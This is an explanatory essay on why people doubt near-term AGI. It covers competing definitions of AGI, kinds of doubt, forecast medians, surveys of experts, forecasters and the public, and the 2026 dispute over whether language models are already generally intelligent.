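# Psychological and social factors in scepticism about near-term AGI

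## What do "AGI", "near-term" and "scepticism" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. Programs have beaten people at single tasks, such as chess, for decades, but a general system could play chess and also draft a contract, find the error in a set of accounts and plan a research project. The term dates from 1997, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Interest in it revived in the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted it. In early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. Many researchers and much of the public do not expect AGI within that time.

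A sceptic about near-term AGI is someone who doubts that AGI will arrive soon. Such a person may like AI or fear it. Their doubt may come from evidence, or from feelings, loyalties and interests, but there is little point in asking which until it is clear exactly what they doubt.

"Near-term" means within about five years of the date on which someone makes the claim, so the window moves. A forecast of AGI by 2030 is near-term today but was not in 2020. Ordinary usage has also shifted towards earlier dates. Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that arguing for human-level AI at any time before 2050 once required strong evidence. In 2016, one author spent 8,500 words defending a chance of more than 10% by 2036. Today, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* describes a researcher whose middle estimate for the automation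 of all remote work is 2045 as a good example of *long* timelines, though that estimate would have seemed early in 2016.

### Why AGI has no agreed definition

The oldest candidate definition of AGI comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed an "imitation game", which a machine wins if people who exchange typed messages with it take it for a human. A machine has now met this standard. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that in March 2025 judges took GPT-4.5, a language model (a program that learns from vast quantities of text to produce more of it), for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. But few researchers now accept the game as a definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that it relies entirely on judges who have no clear idea of intelligence themselves, and adds that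 Turing meant it largely as a device for a philosophical argument.

Economic definitions are based on work rather than conversation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore roles in which being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury. No existing system comes close to "every task". Other definitions set a lower bar. The standard in OpenAI's charter is "most economically valuable work". According to the AI Now Institute, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at AI that can create $100 billion in profits, a definition that can be applied without examining the system itself.

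Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so their skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A program can reach the same strength because engineers wrote the knowledge in, or because they trained it on far more games than any human could play. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's puzzle tests, adopts the same idea in *ARC-AGI Series*, defining AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. A machine could do every office job and still fail this definition if it needed far more examples than a person to learn each one. A machine that picked up new puzzles as fast as a bright child, but knew no law or medicine, might meet the definition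 and still be of no use to an employer.

Not everyone agrees that learning efficiency matters. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AGI has arrived, and that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. A reader objected to this passage in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, arguing that a baby recognises a pattern while a language model needs a huge quantity of data. Both sides accept that the models need far more data than children do, but they disagree about whether that has anything to do with intelligence.

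More evidence about capabilities will not end this kind of argument. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives an example. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disputed whether it counted. Scholars had by then collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Calling something intelligent is also praise, which gives rival camps a reason to fight over the word, and AI companies circulate definitions that suit their own plans.

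The choice of words can move a forecast by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *task*, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, though it is hard to picture one happening without the other.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Chen, quoted by Johnson, says that people in the debate often confuse it with AGI. Someone who insists that no machine will outthink the whole scientific community by 2030 is rejecting near-term superintelligence, but could still expect AGI by then.

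### Four doubts that people confuse

"I don't believe in AGI" can express a doubt about present systems, about present methods, about dates or about effects on society.

Doubt about present systems is the view that they are not intelligent, whatever they produce. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued for this with an old thought experiment about a look-up table that pairs every possible typed question with a good answer. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Good output therefore cannot establish intelligence by itself, because it also matters how the system arrives at that output. This may well be right, but it does not settle the practical question, because a table that did every desk job better than the staff would still put them out of work.

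A person can instead doubt that present methods will reach AGI. On this view, larger language models with more training will run into a limit, and AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. This is a reason to expect AGI later only if the missing idea takes a long time to find.

Scepticism about near-term AGI, in the strict sense, is doubt about when AGI will arrive. Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish a weaker and a stronger form in *Making AI Inevitable*. Weak skeptics make their own long-range predictions and expect slower growth. Strong skeptics think nobody can make such predictions meaningfully, so they don't offer a later date. Fisher and Severini use "skeptic" more broadly, for anyone who doubts that AI will live up to expectations of transforming society.

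The remaining kind of doubt is about effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes jobs or national security. In American factories, productivity gains across the whole sector came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. But Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the gaps will be as long as they were in the past. Software can spread faster than electric motors did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

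Ruth, an invented hospital manager, uses a language model every day and thinks it intelligent. She expects larger versions of it to match skilled professionals at most desk work by 2029. But her hospital took eleven years to get rid of its fax machines, and she expects its wards, rotas and payroll to look much the same in 2035 as they do now. Ruth doubts only that AGI would change society quickly. A journalist who heard her say "nothing much will happen" could easily call her an AGI sceptic, even though she thinks AGI is about three years away. If she later decided that language models could not lead to AGI, she could still expect it by 2029, provided she thought a better method was close.

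Published arguments also move from one of these doubts to another. The AI Now Institute disputes the industry's claim that AGI may be as little as two years off by citing a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Those answers lend some support to a later date, but they concern methods, and a respondent could give the same answer while expecting a breakthrough soon.

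### Doubt, dislike and fear

Doubt is a belief about what will happen. Dislike is an attitude towards AI or the companies that sell it, and fear is an emotion about what AI may do. A person can have any one of these without the others.

People who dread AGI often do so because they expect it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the AI boom of the 2010s, quit Google in May 2023 over fears about the future of AI, and signed a public warning about the risk of extinction that same month. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, dismisses AGI as a "mythology" that hides how shallow present models are. This makes it more opposed to the industry, because it thinks the promise of AGI attracts investment and gives governments an excuse to ignore harms that AI is already causing. Other people enjoy using AI and think AGI is forty years away. A survey question about worry therefore cannot stand in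 for a question about dates, since a respondent who ticks "very concerned" may be thinking of superintelligence in 2029 or of electricity bills.

Feelings might still influence beliefs. Turing described a "heads in the sand" response to thinking machines, in which people hope that such machines are impossible because the consequences would be dreadful. Mikhail Belkin, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that the topic is emotionally charged because it challenges humans' standing as uniquely intelligent. These are conjectures about other people's minds, and two ideas from psychology help make them precise enough to test.

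Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. For example, a couple fall in love with a house, and a surveyor finds damp in the cellar. They pay for a second survey, though they would have signed that afternoon if the first had found nothing. They examine bad news harder than good news, without lying or ignoring the evidence. The second surveyor may correctly find that the cellar is dry, so showing that someone had a motive doesn't show that they are wrong.

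Social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group, such as a profession, a party or the human species. For example, a teacher reads an article saying that schools abroad teach reading better, and feels stung even though it does not mention her or her school. She may then look for flaws in the comparison because she identifies with her profession, which is a form of motivated reasoning.

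Both ideas apply to believers as much as to doubters. A translator has reason to hope that AGI is far off, while an engineer who has savings in AI shares, or who has spent ten years trying to build AGI, has reason to hope that it is close.

### Timelines and medians

A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when AGI will arrive, and a careful one consists of probabilities by year. For example, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25% covers every later year and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

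Alexander's median date for AGI is 2034, meaning that Alexander thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. Alexander's probability for AGI by 2031, five years from 2026, must be between 25% and 50%. That makes near-term AGI less likely than not, but still far more likely than most risks people insure against. Whether to call this scepticism is a matter of taste. Doubt about dates comes in degrees, and a "yes" or "no" leaves out most of that information.

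The median of a forecast is not the same as its mode, which is the single most likely year. Most timelines have a long tail, because AGI could take many decades but cannot arrive before today, and this tail makes the median later than the mode. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers read 2027, the group's mode at the time, as a confident prediction and then compared it with the group's newer medians, as if the two measured the same thing. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026.

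Some median dates are also conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave the probability that most members of their panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then gave a date assuming that this happens. The median answers were 80% and 2050. A forecaster who gave both of those answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their unconditional median would be some years after 2050.

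There are two common ways to combine a group's forecasts. The AI Futures Project, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, takes the median of the forecasters' medians. If five people give 2028, 2030, 2033, 2050 and 2090, the group's figure is 2033, and it would still be 2033 if the last person gave 2300 instead. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, and averaged the curves, so a very late forecast does affect the result. Neither figure by itself shows how much the forecasts differ, such as the 62 years between the earliest and latest in the group of five.

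## Who doubts that AGI is near?

The typical AI expert outside the leading companies expects AGI this century but doubts that it will come within five years. The people who build the most advanced models expect it much sooner, as do some of the forecasters who follow AI most closely. The public's view is harder to determine, because polls taken within weeks of each other have given seemingly contradictory answers.

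### The LEAP panel

The fullest recent evidence about experts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys this panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The institute asks members of the public many of the same questions. Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

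For this wave, the institute defined AGI strictly. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. Some experts who gave late dates might therefore have given earlier ones for AI that merely matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks.

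The median expert gave AGI of this kind an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming that it arrives, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but their median date was slightly earlier, at 2047.

Because these dates are conditional, the chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, and the chance by 2065 is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens in 2057 or 2058 if the forecast rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. For someone answering in 2026, near-term means by 2031, so the typical expert must put the chance of near-term AGI below 20%. This is mild scepticism, since the same expert gives a 20% chance that a machine will outdo most top professionals at their own work within 13 years.

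Multiplying group medians gives only an approximation. Suppose three panel members put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 40%. If it does arrive this century, they put the chance that it comes by 2039 at 60%, 5% and 25% respectively. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But multiplying each member's own two estimates gives 57%, 4% and 10%, and the median of those is 10%.

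The dates also depend on when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 and then five years of argument about whether it counts should therefore answer 2045.

Medians also don't show how widely experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous maths problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

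The public expects slower progress than either experts or superforecasters. In Wave 8 the institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters know less about AI than the experts do, but they gave earlier dates both for this and for AGI.

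### Have the experts changed their minds?

The panel's expectations of AI's effects on society have risen since 2025, but this evidence does not cover when panel members expect AGI. The institute asked in the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in Wave 8 how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

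Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about where the experts had started. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Because the same people answered twice, new members with different views cannot explain the rise among experts and superforecasters.

The institute found that 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. One level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so some of the 74% could have changed their minds considerably.

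An earlier LEAP result needs more careful interpretation. In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" scenario, it can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it resolves most customer complaints. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

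Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose Ana is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, but only Ana is certain that most of the panel will reject the rapid scenario. The institute accepted the point. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, it reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in Wave 8 does not have this problem, because panelists had to give the probability that a majority would agree.

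Another complaint was that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, and that respondents could not choose anything slower. One critic thought it described AGI or something close to it. A member of the institute's team replied that people who expected less could still pick "slow" as the nearest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. If readers can interpret the same scenario so differently, two experts who both choose "slow" may expect very different things.

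### AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. In the 2016 survey, the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which was the first after ChatGPT came out.

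In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers was a 10% chance of such AI by 2027. As a group, they therefore doubted that it was near but did not rule it out. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that expected dates had moved closer again.

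Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, though another recent survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way had a response rate of just 4%. Those who replied could differ from those who did not. AI Impacts tried to limit any bias by paying respondents and hiding the topic in the invitation. It also looked up details of many people who had not replied, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Sarma and colleagues still warn that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Checks on country or career stage cannot fully rule this out, because people who choose to work on AI may think more highly of its prospects than equally informed people who do not.

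A bigger difficulty is that forecasts vary with the wording of the question. The 2023 forecast for when machines could do every task was 2047, but the forecast for every occupation was 2116. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three surveys and write that they do not know the cause.

However, the two versions differed by more than one word. Researchers who got the occupations version first had to estimate when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Having that hard case in mind could easily have led them to give a later date in the main question. The tasks version had no such preliminary questions, and only it told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice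 organisation 80,000 Hours, offers another explanation, which is that respondents may have pictured a world in which people still work as, for example, priests. The instructions did, though, tell them to set aside any advantage that comes simply from being human.

A seemingly trivial change in a question's wording also changes the forecast. AI Impacts gave some researchers a list of years and asked for the probability that machines would be able to do every task by each one. It gave others a list of probabilities and asked for the years. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, in about 2057, while the second put it 17 years away, in about 2040. AI Impacts assigned researchers to the two versions at random, so the wording alone caused the 17-year difference, which is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

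According to 80,000 Hours, the same researchers gave a median 10% chance that AI would be able to replace an AI researcher by 2043. But their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task, which must include all the tasks of AI research, by 2047, only four years later.

Some of the distant dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Researchers who were given years and asked for probabilities usually had to consider 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. If someone thought full automation was unlikely within 50 years, their median date came from a curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers and extended beyond them. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining these curves both require judgement. A date such as 2116 is best read as meaning that many of these researchers think full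 automation will take a very long time.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of the AI researchers surveyed doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question did not ask when AGI would arrive, so a researcher could share this doubt and also give the AI Impacts forecast of 2047, or a much earlier one.

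### Who expects AGI soon?

Leaders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates for AGI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at Davos in early 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

Ordinary employees at Anthropic also expect fast progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, found that 91% of the company's staff surveyed expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Anthropic's staff work with its newest models, but they also chose to work there and may profit if AI succeeds, so the gap does not show which group is right.

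AI researchers' scepticism seems to vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI. The interviewees agreed that it was possible, but those at universities were more sceptical about it leading to explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. The sample is too small to measure this difference across the profession. Someone who doubts explosive growth could still expect AGI by 2030.

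Amateur and professional forecasters also disagree with each other. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines their predictions, have made nearly 2,000 forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, although both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier. 80,000 Hours argues that the site's definition of AGI is too strict because it requires general skill with robots, which a system could lack and still do most office work. It also argues that the definition is too loose because it does not require the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

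The table gives the year by which each group saw a 25% chance of AGI. All the rows except LEAP's come from 80,000 Hours. The LEAP date is calculated from the panel's medians, using the same method as before.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | Meaning of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | No clear definition |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful superforecasters | 2023 | About 2029 | Metaculus definition |
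| Metaculus users | February 2026 | 2029 | Metaculus definition, including robotics |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | About 2042 | Better than top professionals at almost all non-physical work |
| 33 superforecasters | 2022 | 2048 | Metaculus definition |

Samotsvety and the 33 superforecasters used the same definition of AGI, but their dates are almost twenty years apart, partly because the 33 answered before ChatGPT came out. Members of Samotsvety had also studied AI much more closely. That may have given them better information, but people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to study AI. The groups with earlier dates have been more accurate on recent questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters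 and the public had underestimated the past 18 months of progress the most.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it, even if they were the best team in the world. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group changed its forecasts after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. An AI that replaced every AI researcher would not necessarily be AGI, since it might still be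 bad at law or medicine, but many people would expect AGI to follow quickly.

### The public

Polls differ on whether most people expect AI to overtake humans. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults in the week of 29 September. It appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In it, 75% expected someone to develop "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and 67% expected "superhuman" AI. About three weeks later, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 US adults, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025), 61% of them thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

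Public opinion is unlikely to have reversed in three weeks, and the margins of error are far too small to explain the difference. But the questions were very different. Bryson Gillette first described superhuman AI to respondents, with examples such as inventing new technologies and designing better AI systems, and told them that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it. Respondents then considered how it might be developed, for instance with minimal safeguards, or prevented, for instance by the government. By then, someone who had never thought about the subject had a concrete picture of the technology and knew that large companies were working on it.

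YouGov's respondents instead judged the statement "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence." This contains two claims, and someone who is sure of the first may call the whole statement likely without thinking much about the second. "Human intelligence" is also vague. It could mean that of an average person, the cleverest person alive or humanity as a whole, and some people may include feelings or wisdom in it.

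The same respondents also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Android Central reports that 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can. Since 61% thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and the two figures add up to 125%, at least a quarter of the sample must have held both views. These are just about compatible, because AI could equal humans at everything without surpassing them at anything. But 63% also thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, so at least 24% believed both this and that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence.

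People may not have noticed the conflict, because they rated each statement separately. "Somewhat likely" can also mean anything from "it could happen" to "I expect it". And some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. A poll that made people choose between "AI will surpass human intelligence" and "AI will never surpass human intelligence" would avoid most of these problems, but it would measure doubt about near-term AGI only if it also gave a date.

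By July 2026, many Americans thought AI was already at least as good at thinking as the average person. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, a poll of 1,110 adult citizens, 33% thought it was better, 25% about the same and 29% worse. On factual questions, 44% rated AI above people and 18% below, but on questions requiring creativity, 25% rated it above and 37% below. A person could therefore believe that AI already thinks better than most people and still doubt that it will ever write as well as a novelist.

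People who know more about what AI can do are more likely to expect advanced AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on this, and 86% of high scorers expected someone to develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers. The test itself may account for some of this difference, since people who underrate present AI will score badly and may expect less of future AI for the same reason. Self-rated knowledge did not show the same pattern, as 71% of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert expected expert-level AI, slightly fewer than the 78% of those who claimed only a working knowledge.

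Americans seem to expect much less of AI in their own jobs than in scientific discovery. Sacher and colleagues found that only 5% of US workers thought AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, although 39% of US adults expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. These answers need not conflict, because a machine that discovers a new drug may still be unable to fit a boiler or lift a patient. More than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI could do that much of their own jobs, but they work mostly on computers, so their answers would differ somewhat from the public's even if both groups agreed about the future of AI.

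## Can present methods reach AGI?

Most AI researchers in the AAAI's survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Critics of those approaches argue that language models imitate understanding without having it, fail on unfamiliar problems, and have no model of the physical world. They add that the models stop learning once they are released, and do better on tests than at work. Results from 2026 are relevant to all these arguments, and weaken some far more than others.

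No leading language model now relies on text prediction alone. A company first trains a very large program to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, software checks the answers, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Engineers also put the model inside a harness, ordinary software that lets it run programs, browse the web and keep notes during a long task. Someone who says that language models cannot reach AGI may be thinking only of the text prediction.

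### The dispute in *Nature*

In a February 2026 Comment in *Nature*, a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a specialist in data and policy argued that AGI already exists (Chen et al.). They use a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can, and they propose judging machines as people judge each other. People decide whether a colleague understands accounting from what the colleague says and does, without examining the colleague's brain, and no single test settles the matter.

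Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires a system to read, write and hold an adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues argued that leading models had met the first two, and that insisting on the third would be unfair because hardly any human meets it.

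Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections. One is that language models have no goals of their own and act only when a user asks them to. Chen and colleagues reply that an Oracle of Delphi that answered every question correctly but never spoke first would still be intelligent. Another is that intelligence needs a body. They reply that people would consider an alien who communicated only by radio intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. A third is that models "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with confidence. They reply that humans also have false memories and assert them confidently, and that nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

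Some readers of Daily Nous found these replies too quick. Will Conner thought that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals when its situation changes, and that the oracle example assumes otherwise. Daniel Story pointed out that the Comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, yet accuses critics of bias towards humans when they count tasks that involve moving. On hallucination, a third reader noted that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of their answers to double-check, whereas a language model's errors are hard to predict. An employer would care about that difference even if both made the same number of mistakes.

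The best-known reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by the academics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they argue originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues treat success on tests as evidence of this competence, but a company can train a model on questions very like those in the test. Eugene Goostman, an early chatbot, reportedly passed a version of Turing's test with conversational tricks that fooled non-experts.

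The complaint about tests is good, but the appeal to history is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which an agent's intelligence is the sum of the scores it would achieve in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. This total depends only on the agent's behaviour. Someone who adopts the definition can say that present models would score badly, but cannot also object, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues do, that behaviour is the wrong thing to measure.

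A less noticed problem is whom the machine has to match. *Turing cycles (2026)*, a reader's blog post arguing that the Comment asks the wrong question, objects that it shifts from general intelligence to AGI. An ordinary person has general intelligence but cannot design a building, animate a film and find a security flaw in a web server. The case that AGI existed in February 2026 is fairly strong if AGI means matching one such person at tasks on a computer. But if it means matching skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, the machine has to compete with the architect, the animator and the security expert, and olympiad medals do not show that it can. The Comment also suggests that some resistance to its conclusion is emotional, but its argument does not depend on this.

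### Imitation and understanding

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that language models are getting better at statistically approximating intelligent behaviour, and that this is different from intelligence. They compare the models to pigeons that researchers trained in the 1960s to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but nobody took this as proof that they could reason.

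Their most relevant evidence comes from a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings of people and models often agreed. But when the evidence about a source was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident rating. A test that recorded only the ratings would not have shown this difference.

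If language models only imitate, they should fail where there is nothing to imitate. Open problems in mathematics are a good test because nobody has written down the answers. Models had already solved some of the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues gave these proofs little weight, since some Erdős problems had stayed open only because few people had tried them. They also cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the proofs came mainly from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques.

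Much bigger results followed in the autumn of 2026. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. In early November a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Later that month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which computer scientists had sought for decades. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". A proof made with AI also settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was probably the most famous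 open problem in mathematics.

The problems are too well known for obscurity to explain these results. The objection that AI only recombines known ideas is harder to assess, because human mathematicians also build on known techniques. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee of outside experts that accepted the Yang–Mills proof complained that the proof gave too little credit to the earlier human work behind it. But mathematicians had the same earlier work and had not finished the proof. If recombining known ideas is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, being limited to recombination is much less serious than it sounds.

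There is also more direct evidence against the view that models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. In its strong form, this view holds that surface features, such as which words tend to occur together, ultimately explain everything a model does. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots (2026)* tests this view with tasks that resemble small invented languages, and presents evidence that models form abstractions based on meaning. This makes the strong form harder to defend, though it doesn't show that models understand as people do.

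Some critics would not change their minds whatever the models did. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people credit each other with intelligence because they have no other explanation of what people do, whereas they can explain what language models do by the fact that engineers built them to predict words. Vannacci would accept that a machine is generally intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. But a complete account of any machine's mechanism would explain its behaviour, even if the machine were intelligent. By the same reasoning, humans would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

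In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) identifies functionalism as the philosophical assumption behind the Comment. Functionalism is the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. Philosophers have disputed it for decades, and no test result will settle it. The charge of imitation therefore remains tenable as a view about minds, but results in mathematics have refuted it as a prediction that language models would never solve hard and truly new problems.

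### Unfamiliar problems

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. On this view, a model can know a vast amount and still struggle with a small puzzle that a person would solve in minutes, if the puzzle is unlike anything in the model's training. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to expose this weakness, and for years models did poorly on them.

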